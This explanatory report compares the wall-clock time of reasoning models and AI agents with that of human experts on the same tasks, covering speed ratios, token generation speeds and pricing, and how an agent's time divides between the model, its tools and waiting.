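# How long reasoning models and AI agents take on hard tasks, compared with human experts

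## The claimed speed advantage and how to measure it

Writers on artificial intelligence often assume that a system able to do an expert's job would do it ten or a hundred times faster, but current systems can spend minutes, hours or days on a hard task. A model that reasons for an hour is faster than an expert who needs a day but slower than one who needs forty minutes, so comparing their speed requires timing both on the same task. For the AI, the relevant measure is wall-clock time, the time between handing over the task and getting the result.

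A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *Why we need more compute for inference* uses a conversion of 0.75 words per token, at which a person reads about six tokens a second. A model produces tokens one at a time because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Generation speed is the number of tokens per second that one running copy of a model produces for one task.

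A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI tuned o1's step-by-step working with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so that the model spends longer on a problem before it replies. The model writes this working, or reasoning chain, as one continuous stream, and its output goes back into it as input, according to ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI.

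An agent is a model that works in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) use "agent" for the model inside its harness in *AgentTime*, a study of how well agents keep to a requested working time. An agent step is one turn of the loop, consisting of one call to the model and the actions it triggers.

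### The claims and the objection

The range of 10 to 100 comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a future "powerful AI" that can "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed". He added that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the AI uses, may limit this speed. In a footnote, he based the range on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. For a 500-word page, a person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes and a person who types one word a second needs a little over eight, so the AI would be about 60 times faster at reading and 25 times faster at writing. The range therefore describes reading and writing speed, not measured times for finished work.

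Amodei repeats the definition and its caveat in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He also describes AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans" while taking ten cognitive actions for each one a human takes, and does not reconcile the two numbers.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is a companion paper to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the AI company's top coder. The company could also run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget. The speedup refers to the time taken to finish a task, so the agents need not write or "think" 30 times faster. This is a stronger claim than Amodei's because it concerns finished tasks, but the figure is a threshold in a forecast and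 was not measured on any existing system.

Such figures rest on an argument from hardware. Gwern, an essayist who writes on AI, points out that circuits switch far faster than neurons, and that AI systems might end up much faster than people without being much more intelligent. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects to comparing clock speed directly with neuron firing. A model passes its input through many layers in sequence for every token, and the chips Erdil considered could process about 50 sequential tokens a second. Better models also tend to need more time per token. GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5 but more useful on any task that required thought.

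The objection is stronger for reasoning models and agents, whose long chains of reasoning and sequential steps may use up whatever speed advantage remains. Suppose a model writes *a* times faster than an expert but needs *r* times as many words to reach the same answer. Its advantage on writing alone is *a*/*r*, so if both are 25, it has none. An hour of reasoning at 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens, or about 135,000 words. A fast typist would need more than 37 hours to type that much, but this does not show who would finish first, because experts do not solve problems by typing that many words.

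The time an agent spends on each step adds up in the same way. In eight customer-service cases that *Exstill* (2026) analyses, reasoning made up 86% of the tokens the agent wrote. The agent cannot use a tool until it has finished writing the request, and the customer gets no reply until the reasoning ends. With a small model that takes about two milliseconds a token, a turn of a thousand tokens takes two to three seconds and a case of fifteen turns takes half a minute, excluding the time tools take to run. At 50 tokens a second, the same case would take five minutes.

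In the discussion under Erdil's post, one participant claimed that AI has done every task it could do at all far faster than people. Erdil replied that the chess engines of 1997, running on ordinary computers, needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the top players to match them. The participant answered that people also play better with more time, and may improve faster than the engine does. That is true, but for a while a machine could still play at that level only by taking much longer.

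### The speed ratio and the parts of wall-clock time

The speed ratio is human wall-clock time divided by AI wall-clock time on the same task, so a ratio above 1 means the AI is faster. The ratio is undefined if the AI cannot do the task, and it depends heavily on when timing stops.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional office work, calculated speed ratios for 220 tasks that took experts 404 minutes on average. (The experts reported their own times, and other professionals checked them.) GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning chain, was 327 times faster than the experts. The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 were 161 and 90 times faster, so the ratio fell as the models improved. These ratios count only the time until the model submits its work, whatever the quality. Patwardhan and colleagues then added 109 minutes for an expert to review the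 result, plus the full human working time whenever the model's version failed to beat the human one, which happened 61% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio dropped from 90 to 1.12 and GPT-4o's from 327 to 0.87, so GPT-5 saved time despite being slower, while trying GPT-4o first took more time than it saved. The calculation is biased against the models because it leaves out the time needed to review human work and assumes that human work is always acceptable.

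AI wall-clock time itself splits into parts:

**AI wall-clock time = sequential tokens ÷ generation speed + tool time + waiting**

Sequential tokens are those that the model must write one after another. When several copies write in parallel, only the longest chain counts. Tool time is the time that programs, searches and tests take to run. Waiting covers the pause before the first token, queues, the harness's processing and any delay for a human reply. Retries add to every term. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses much the same formula, with tool time as the delay per call multiplied by the number of calls.

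The split separates how much a model writes from how fast its provider runs it. On OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer, *cua-speedrun* (2026) replaces the measured time with the computer's own time plus the time needed to generate the model's tokens at a uniform 100 a second. Anthropic's Opus wrote 1,795 tokens per task and OpenAI's Astra 1,579, which would take about 18 and 16 seconds at that rate. Long runs can also include idle time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, in 14 of 158 reviewed GPT-6 Astra runs the agent went to sleep after appearing to finish.

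Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits the speedup from faster generation. If a share *f* of the total time speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole task speeds up by a factor of 1/((1−*f*) + *f*/*s*). However large *s* is, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1−*f*), because the remaining share takes as long as before.

Take an expert who needs four hours for a programming task and spends 24 minutes of them waiting for tests to run. The other 216 minutes of reading, thinking and typing make *f* equal to 0.9. An AI that follows the same steps must wait for the same tests:

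| AI's speed at reading, thinking and writing | AI wall-clock time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 46 minutes | 5.3 |
| 30 times human | 31 minutes | 7.7 |
| 100 times human | 26 minutes | 9.2 |
| unlimited | 24 minutes | 10 |

Tools take up a larger share of an agent's time than of this expert's. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which describes a system for starting tool calls early, measured tool time at 35% of wall-clock time on one set of coding tasks and 40% on another. If those agents generated text instantly, they would be at most 2.9 times as fast on the first set and 2.5 times as fast on the second.

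Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same reasoning to AI research. They expect superhuman coders to speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall research progress only about fivefold, because people must still wait for experiments and discuss the results. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold gain would mean that coding originally took about four fifths of the time. Their estimate is instead a best guess built from several separate gains, and they have since published a revised model.

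The law holds only if the work itself stays the same. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of its limits over time, such as laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. An agent that found a way to run fewer tests would likewise exceed the ceiling of 10 in the table.

### Time horizon, agent-hours and cost

The time horizon of an AI is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve in which the probability of success falls as the human time rises:

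probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as *t* grows, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The formula does not include the AI's running time, so a model with a two-hour horizon might take five minutes or five hours on a two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone, and notes in passing that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

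Agent-hours are the running times of all copies added together. METR estimates that about 1,000 evaluation runs should in theory finish in about a day. If each run took two hours, they would use 2,000 agent-hours in that day. Running more copies does not shorten a task whose steps depend on one another, and for the same reason METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The superhuman coder in AI 2027 would have 30 times the copies and 30 times the speed, and so 900 times the labour, but any single task would still take one thirtieth of the human time.

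A model's cost advantage can differ from its speed advantage. In the GDPval comparison, GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the experts, before review. An operator can also lower costs by accepting slower responses. A chip that serves sixteen agents at once has higher throughput (more tokens per second across all users), but *Exstill* points out that each agent's turn takes longer.

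### The human baseline

The numerator of the speed ratio is a human baseline, the measured time that skilled people need for the same task under stated conditions. Changing those conditions can change the ratio more than a new generation of chips would.

Familiarity with the work has the largest measured effect on how long people take. Kwa and colleagues timed both maintainers and outside contractors on real issues from one of METR's code repositories. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An agent that made that fix in 10 minutes would be about eight times faster than the contractor but half as fast as the maintainer. Across the four issues with times for both groups, maintainers were roughly 5 to 18 times faster. Four issues are a small sample, but the gap between maintainers and contractors is as large as many of the speed advantages that people claim for AI.

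The measured speed advantage also depends on the skill of the people being timed. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and one of the paper's main authors at METR later wrote that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. A ratio against METR's baseline is therefore not comparable with the AI 2027 figure, which compares AI with the company's top coder. Human times also differ in whether people could use AI. METR prohibited AI tools on one set of tasks and discarded attempts that had used them, but allowed them on another set.

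On long tasks, an agent's speed advantage depends on whether it is measured in calendar time or working time. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, since people cannot work around the clock. An agent that worked at human pace without a break would finish those 167 hours in seven days. It would be more than four times as fast as a person in calendar time but no faster in working time, so a comparison has to state which it uses.

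Many human baselines include only successful attempts. For one of their task sets, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successes from about 460 attempts. They dropped the failures because some people lacked the expertise and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early, but they acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are. Underestimating the human time understates the AI's speed ratio.

Dropping the AI's failures has the opposite effect. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of biological image analysis, the runs with the worst results took a median of 21 minutes and the good ones 10. On the reverse-engineering challenges in *Reveree* (2026), failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones. If we treat BIABench's medians as averages and assume that an agent succeeds half the time, it will fail once, on average, before it succeeds. The expected time to a good result is then 31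 minutes instead of 10, provided that somebody can tell at once which runs have failed.

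## Generation speed and the time a reasoning chain takes

A reasoning model working without tools spends nearly all of its wall-clock time generating its reasoning chain. That time therefore depends on the chain's length and on the generation speed, which a provider can raise at extra cost.

### Why tokens come one at a time

A language model is a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by some of the model's weights (numbers set during training), and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a prediction, from which the model picks one token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Each pass needs the token picked in the previous one, so a chain of 60,000 tokens takes about 60,000 passes in a row, and a second copy of the model cannot work ahead on the later ones.

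Reading is faster than writing because the whole prompt exists at the start, so the model can process all its tokens together. In this phase, called prefill, the model stores its intermediate results for every token in a cache. In the next phase, decoding, it reads the cache on each pass and adds the results for one token. This difference in speed is why Amodei's figures gave AI a larger lead over people in reading than in writing.

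The layers also have to run in order, and Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses this to calculate a limit of about 50 tokens a second. The basic operation in each layer is a matrix multiplication. On Nvidia's A100 graphics chip (GPU), a multiplication large enough to use the hardware well takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications in each does 200 of them one after another, which takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. Clock speed is a poor guide to this rate because any useful piece of work takes many clock cycles. Fetching data from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next level takes 200 to 350. A GPU runs at about a billion cycles a second, which is at least ten million times the rate at which connections between neurons typically fire (one to a hundred times a second),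 but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster the GPU thinks.

The estimate assumes that the provider wants to keep the chip busy. By Erdil's figures, an A100 can finish a small multiplication in about 4.5 microseconds. Two hundred of those would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow more than 1,000 tokens a second but leave most of the chip's capacity idle. Fifty tokens a second was therefore closer to an economic limit than a physical one. Erdil's point about clock speed still holds, since even at 1,000 tokens a second the chip goes through about a million clock cycles for each token.

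### Speed, throughput and price

Newer chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes, all of which the chips must fetch from memory on every decoding pass. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so the fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds. For a small group of users, the arithmetic takes far less time than the fetch, so generation speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can move out of memory each second.

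Real systems run slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its equations to 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached about 30% of their stated bandwidth and 65% of their stated arithmetic speed. Each token also had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds from communication between chips, scheduling and similar overheads. That delay alone would limit a model to 200 passes a second, however few people were using it.

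The chips fetch the weights once per pass, whether the pass serves one user or a thousand. Providers therefore process many users' requests together, a practice known as batching. Each extra user adds only a little work, namely reading that user's cache and doing that user's arithmetic. If *B* is the number of users on the rack, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, Epoch AI's equations with the three corrections give roughly

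time for 1,000 tokens each, in milliseconds = 5,000 + the larger of (2,897 + 1.67*B*) and 2.31*B*

The first expression in the brackets is the time spent moving data and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. The rack costs the same to run in every case, so the cost of a token falls as throughput rises:

| Users served together | Tokens a second for each user | Throughput of the rack (tokens a second) | Cost per token, relative to the last row |
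|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 | 3.4 |
| 4,500 | 65 | 292,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 | 1 |

Cutting the number of users from 10,000 to 4,500 nearly doubles each user's speed and raises the cost per token by about a fifth. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 adds only 18% to the speed and makes each token cost more than eight times as much, because the fixed delay and fetching the weights take as long for a small group as for a large one. These figures are for one model on one type of rack, but any provider faces a similar trade-off.

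Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* compares batching to a bus. A bus that leaves as soon as one passenger boards is quick for that passenger but wasteful for everyone else. A reader pointed out that waiting for a batch to fill delays only the first token. After that, a small batch generates tokens faster because each pass involves less work, and Goedecke suggested changing the analogy to lighter buses that drive faster.

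Long chains make the trade-off worse because the cache grows with every token, and the chips must read all of a user's cache on each pass. The last tokens of a long chain therefore cost more to produce than the first. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when they are 128,000 tokens long. OpenAI charges one and a half times its normal output price once a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic's output price stays the same at any length. Epoch AI cautions in a separate study that such prices need not follow the cost of running the model.

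Speculative decoding gets around part of the memory limit. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which is possible because the guessed tokens already exist, as the tokens of a prompt do. The main model keeps the guesses that match its own predictions and discards the rest. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple decoding throughput for a group of a given size, but the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times because prefill does not speed up. The method stops helping once the group is so large that arithmetic takes longer than fetching data. At three tokens a pass, each of the 100 users in the table's first row would get about 370 tokens a second.

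### Speeds on offer in late 2026

Standard service for leading models still runs at about the speed that Erdil calculated. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 45 to 49 tokens a second, depending on how much effort the user asked for. Artificial Analysis measured 52 to 67 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 42 to 45 for Kimi K3. These speeds vary with demand and the provider's software, and Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 71 in another reading. Chips have improved a great deal since the A100, so providers have presumably used most of the gain to run larger models and serve more users from each chip.

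Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, $80 per million output tokens instead of $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If Fable 5.2 normally runs at about the speed of Fable 5.1, fast mode would reach 130 to 170 tokens a second. OpenAI offers the same speedup for GPT-5.6 Sol and guarantees more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a million output tokens at $50 for standard service, $100 for fast mode, and $25 for two slower services, Batch and Flex.

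The premium for speed has come down. Anthropic's first fast mode, introduced in February 2026, made Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times as fast at six times the price (Willison, 2026). By Opus 4.8, the fast-mode price had dropped from $150 to $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*. Anthropic has not published how its fast mode works. Goedecke guessed that it was serving smaller groups of users, and a reader suggested more aggressive speculative decoding instead. Either would explain why faster tokens cost more.

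In October 2026, OpenAI introduced an even faster service, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) gives its speed as up to eight times that of the standard service. Based on the standard speeds Artificial Analysis measured, that would be at most 360 to 390 tokens a second. The eightfold figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell chips, and according to Harris, OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on them.

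Specialized chips reached higher speeds earlier, though at first with a weaker model. In early 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at more than 1,000 tokens a second, against about 65 for GPT-5.3-Codex. It ran on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Goedecke gives the chip's area as 70 square inches, against just over one for a common Nvidia chip. Its 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory give the processor much faster access to the model's weights. Spark was smaller and less capable than the full model, and in Goedecke's experience it got confused and made errors in tool calls that the full model would have avoided. Goedecke thought a sixfold gain in speed was not worth 20% more mistakes, since users spend more time dealing with mistakes than waiting for text. Large models can also run this fast. Readers pointed out that Cerebras already served GLM-4.7,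 which has about 355 billion weights, at 1,000 tokens a second, presumably by spreading it over several chips.

### Whether today's speeds are a limit

Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that no law of nature limits AI to human speed and that current systems are far from the physical limit. Gwern starts from a demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights, running on Cerebras hardware at 1,500 tokens a second, wrote a program in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to shorten that time and would not be surprised if together they cut it to about 10 milliseconds.

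Some of the ten shorten each pass. A developer could merge several layers into one, remove operations that take a lot of compute, run the chip at a higher clock speed with better cooling, or build a chip with one model's weights permanently wired into its circuits. Others reduce the number of passes. A programming language designed for AI could express a program in far fewer tokens, and training could shorten a reasoning chain or replace it with a few passes that produce no text. The two effects would multiply, so generating a fifth as many tokens five times as fast would take 1/25 of the time.

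Nobody has combined all ten methods, and Gwern's 10 milliseconds is a guess about one short programming task. Several of the methods also reduce quality somewhat, and Erdil's objection that better models need more time per token applies to those. Later evidence supports both writers. Fast modes and Ultrafast have shown that a leading model can run several times faster than the standard service, as Gwern would expect. But the standard service has stayed near 50 tokens a second while models improved, which suggests that most customers prefer a better or cheaper model to a faster one.

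A commenter on Erdil's post considered an extreme case of the hardware argument, a machine in which every weight has its own multiplying circuit, as each connection in the brain has its own synapse. The commenter calculated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain, but that a model with 175 billion weights would need as much silicon as 310,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The commenter did not expect anyone to build it, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon. Erdil called the calculation speculative and doubted that signals could cross so large a machine quickly enough.

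### How long a chain can grow before a person finishes first

Consider a chain of 60,000 tokens, roughly 45,000 words. At the speeds above it takes between one minute and 22:

| Service | Tokens a second | Time for 60,000 tokens | Tokens written in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45 | 22 minutes | 162,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard (early 2026) | 65 | 15 minutes | 234,000 |
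| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode (early 2026) | 170 | 6 minutes | 612,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, at its ceiling | 360 | 3 minutes | 1.3 million |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model (early 2026) | 1,000 | 1 minute | 3.6 million |

An expert who solves the same problem in ten minutes would beat the two standard services and lose to the other three. The last column gives the break-even for a task that takes a person an hour. In general, the AI and the person finish together when the time the AI spends writing equals the human time minus everything else the AI has to wait for:

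**break-even length = generation speed × (human time − tool time − waiting)**

A model that generates 65 tokens a second, with no tools and no waiting, finishes before a person if it writes fewer than 234,000 sequential tokens for each hour the person needs. If its tools take 20 minutes of that hour, the threshold falls to 156,000 tokens.

Measured token counts are mostly well below the break-even for an hour. Artificial Analysis runs each model on its Intelligence Index, a set of difficult tests that includes programming, physics problems and professional documents, and reports the average time per task. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons. Multiplying the time by the measured speed gives an estimate of the tokens written per task:

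| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Estimated tokens per task | Wait before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 3.1 | 9,000 | 3 seconds |
| medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18,000 | 6 seconds |
| high | 55 | 8.0 | 23,000 | 37 seconds |
| extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 27,000 | 97 seconds |
| max | 57 | 19.2 | 52,000 | 200 seconds |

The estimates assume that the model spends all of its time generating tokens. Artificial Analysis's totals fit this assumption, since the model generated 54.3 million tokens over the whole index at max effort and 10.3 million at low effort, about the same ratio as the estimates. Any time spent using tools would be extra.

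At max effort, GPT-6 Astra takes about 19 minutes to write the 52,000 tokens it uses on the average task. Artificial Analysis gives no human times for these tasks, so its data can't show whether an expert would be faster. Going from extra high to max effort adds more time than any other step up. It doubles the time and raises the score by two points, so a user who needs an answer quickly loses little by choosing extra high.

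Most of those 52,000 tokens probably do not form a single chain, because many of the tests are agent tasks in which the model writes, acts and writes again. The wait before the answer begins is a better measure of how long one chain takes. At max effort it is 200 seconds, enough for about 9,000 tokens. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 249 seconds at the highest setting and under two seconds at low effort. At 67 tokens a second, the longer wait would be enough for nearly 17,000 tokens. The waits at the highest settings are short compared with an hour of expert work, but long compared with the time an expert needs for a question they can answer on sight.

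Output limits also cap how long a single response can take. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra to 128,000 output tokens per response, which takes about 47 minutes at 45 tokens a second. Longer work has to span several responses, as it routinely does with agents. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 at max effort took more than 36 minutes per task and averaged 103 passes through its loop, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Each pass averaged about 21 seconds, so the runs were long because they had many passes.

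### Why tokens per second are a poor measure of thought

A commenter on Erdil's post estimated that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, more than a hundred times what an average developer writes. The commenter conceded that models of the time could produce little beyond routine code at that rate, and that producing a lot of useless text does not count as thinking fast.

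Typing speed is also a poor measure of how fast an expert works, because most of an expert's thinking is never typed. Part of a reasoning chain is the AI's equivalent of that thinking, such as trying an approach, checking it and dropping it. Comparing generation speed with typing speed therefore counts the AI's working-out and its answer but only the expert's answer, which makes the AI look faster than it is.

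Models also differ in how many tokens they use for a task and how much computing each token takes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents while using fewer tokens than any other agent in the index. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, those models will give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would shorten the wait even at the same generation speed. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described that model as "lightly looped". A looped model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token, so it does more computing per token and writes out less of its reasoning.

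Erdil proposed comparing computation instead. By one estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as an H100. A leading model of the time needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so computation equal to the brain's could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. On that basis, Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. One commenter objected that a chip's rating counts the arithmetic results it delivers, whereas the figure for the brain is a guess about its internal activity, and some other process might reach the same conclusions with much less arithmetic. Neither measure gives the time to a correct answer, which is needed to calculate the speed ratio.

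Another participant proposed comparing times only on tasks that both people and language models can do, and estimated that the models were ten to a hundred times faster on those. The participant also predicted that if future systems could improve their answers by searching longer, as the old chess programs did, they might become slower than people again on the hardest tasks while staying faster on easy ones.

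## Tools, steps and waiting in an agent's working time

An agent spends wall-clock time generating text, using tools and waiting. In 2026 several research groups timed these parts separately. The model accounted for nearly all the time in some of their runs and about a tenth in others.

### One step of the loop

At the start of each step, the harness sends the model its context, which contains the instructions, everything the model has written so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model reuses cached computation for text it has already processed, so it only processes what is new. It then reasons and writes a tool call, a short request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context. The next step cannot start until the output arrives, because the model's next action depends on it.

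*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for their own work. The median model call read 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. With Codex, the first token took about 3.1 seconds and the rest followed at about 61 a second. A call that writes 214 tokens therefore takes about 6.6 seconds, and nearly half of that passes before any text appears. At 1,000 tokens a second, the speed of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, the call would still take 3.3 seconds, so writing 16 times as fast would only halve the time.

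On average, a developer's request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. The model calls averaged 523 output tokens each, well above the median. At the median speeds Zhu and colleagues measured, the model calls would take roughly two of the 4.3 minutes, leaving more than half for the tools. The longest 1% of sessions had at least 1,107 steps that followed a tool result. Even at 6.6 seconds each, the model calls in such a session would take two hours.

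When a long session nears the model's context limit, the harness has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 3,170 compactions in 35,037 sessions from one day of a deployed coding service. Each took 156 seconds on average, and the slowest 1% took about 13 minutes or more. Among the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, those that needed compaction had 3.7 compactions on average, which would add nearly ten minutes at 156 seconds each.

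### The split between model, tools and start-up

The model takes up most of the time when the tools have little to do. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with two self-hosted, openly available models of about 30 billion weights. Across five sets of tasks in data analysis, programming and general research, the model accounted for 71 to 98% of the running time and tools for the rest. The model's share was highest on DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, at 96 to 98%. Tools reached 29% on GAIA, whose questions often require web searches. Some of that tool time was model time, because the main agent can start a helper agent and Yuan and colleagues count the helper's whole run as a tool call. On GAIA those calls lasted between 5 and 15 minutes on average, depending on the model.

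Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, also counted the time before the agent starts work. They ran Claude Code 144 times on real software issues and found that the model took 40 to 45% of the time, tools 13 to 24% and start-up 31 to 48%. Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. The containers averaged 3.5 gigabytes, and most of the start-up time was spent adjusting file ownership in them, which took longer for larger containers. The figures exclude the time to download the containers.

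Start-up happens once per task, so it takes a smaller share of longer runs. These runs averaged 5 to 11 minutes, depending on the model, but a few minutes of start-up would hardly matter in a run of several hours. Excluding start-up, tools took 20% of the time with one model and 35% with the other, much closer to the range Yuan and colleagues found.

Tools take a larger share when they do heavy computing. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each of four tasks in astronomy and genomics. The agents had to find a published scientific model, work out how to run it and apply it to new data. One task also required training the model further. Tools took 54 to 73% of the time.

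Chang and colleagues timed ten kinds of agent, including coding agents, web-search agents and office assistants. In five of the ten, the parts other than the language model took at least as much time as the model. The most extreme, a machine-learning research agent, spent 90% of its time running experiments, and its requests could take several hours.

### Why the shares differ

How working time divides between the model and its tools depends most on the type of request, even with the same agent. Chang and colleagues ran Claude Code with one model on six kinds of request. The model took up to 90% of the time on questions about films, business data and databases, whereas tools took up to 84% on requests that moved data between systems or looked up maps and encyclopaedia pages. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation with a Gemini model. Searching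 a local copy of Wikipedia took 62% of the time in question answering, calls to outside websites took 49% in web search, and running commands took 39% in coding.

Tools take a smaller share of an agent's time when the model is slow. The largest Qwen model used by Wiedmann and colleagues generated 70 tokens a second, and tools took 55% of its time. Yuan and colleagues measured at most 30 to 34 tokens a second for each agent in tests of how many agents their hardware could serve. At 30 tokens a second, the Qwen model's part would have taken 2.3 times as long, and the tools' share would have dropped to 34% even though the tools would have run for just as long. Chang and colleagues replaced two of the models in a web-research agent with slower ones (21 tokens a second instead of 51). The models' share of the time rose from 38 to 49%, and the total running time rose from 10 to 14 hours.

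Busy servers also slow the model down. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents sharing their hardware from 15 to 25, the agents' contexts no longer fit in the cache, and each agent's speed dropped from 30 tokens a second to 10.

How an agent's time is divided also depends on the harness. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three openly available harnesses on the same tasks. Tools took between 13 and 48% of the time, depending on the harness and the type of task, and the harness's own processing took up to 9%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared complete agents on a task that required rewriting existing programs. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 85 minutes on average, with runs between 10 and 177 minutes, and GPT-5.5 in Codex took 17.5 minutes. The comparison does not show how much of this roughly fivefold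 gap comes from the model, the harness or the provider's servers.

Some of the variation is due to chance. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times with the same setup, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agent wrote a different solution each time.

Retries lengthen many runs. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of runs with one model and 97% with the other. These repeats took 7% of the total time with the first model and 21% with the second. Rerunning tests after a change is normal, but some agents get stuck. With reasoning turned off, one of the models tested by Yuan and colleagues failed in 95% of its 2,757 attempts to edit files on one set of tasks, and it averaged 109 steps per task. Reasoning makes each step longer, but with it turned on the model averaged 18 steps.

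### What a faster model would gain

By Amdahl's law, a model that took no time at all would make the run 1/(share of time outside the model) times as fast:

| Agents | Time outside the model | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Data questions (Yuan and colleagues) | 2–4% | 25 to 50 |
| Questions that need web searches (Yuan and colleagues) | up to 29% | 3.4 |
| Coding, without start-up (Zheng and colleagues) | 20–35% | 2.9 to 5.1 |
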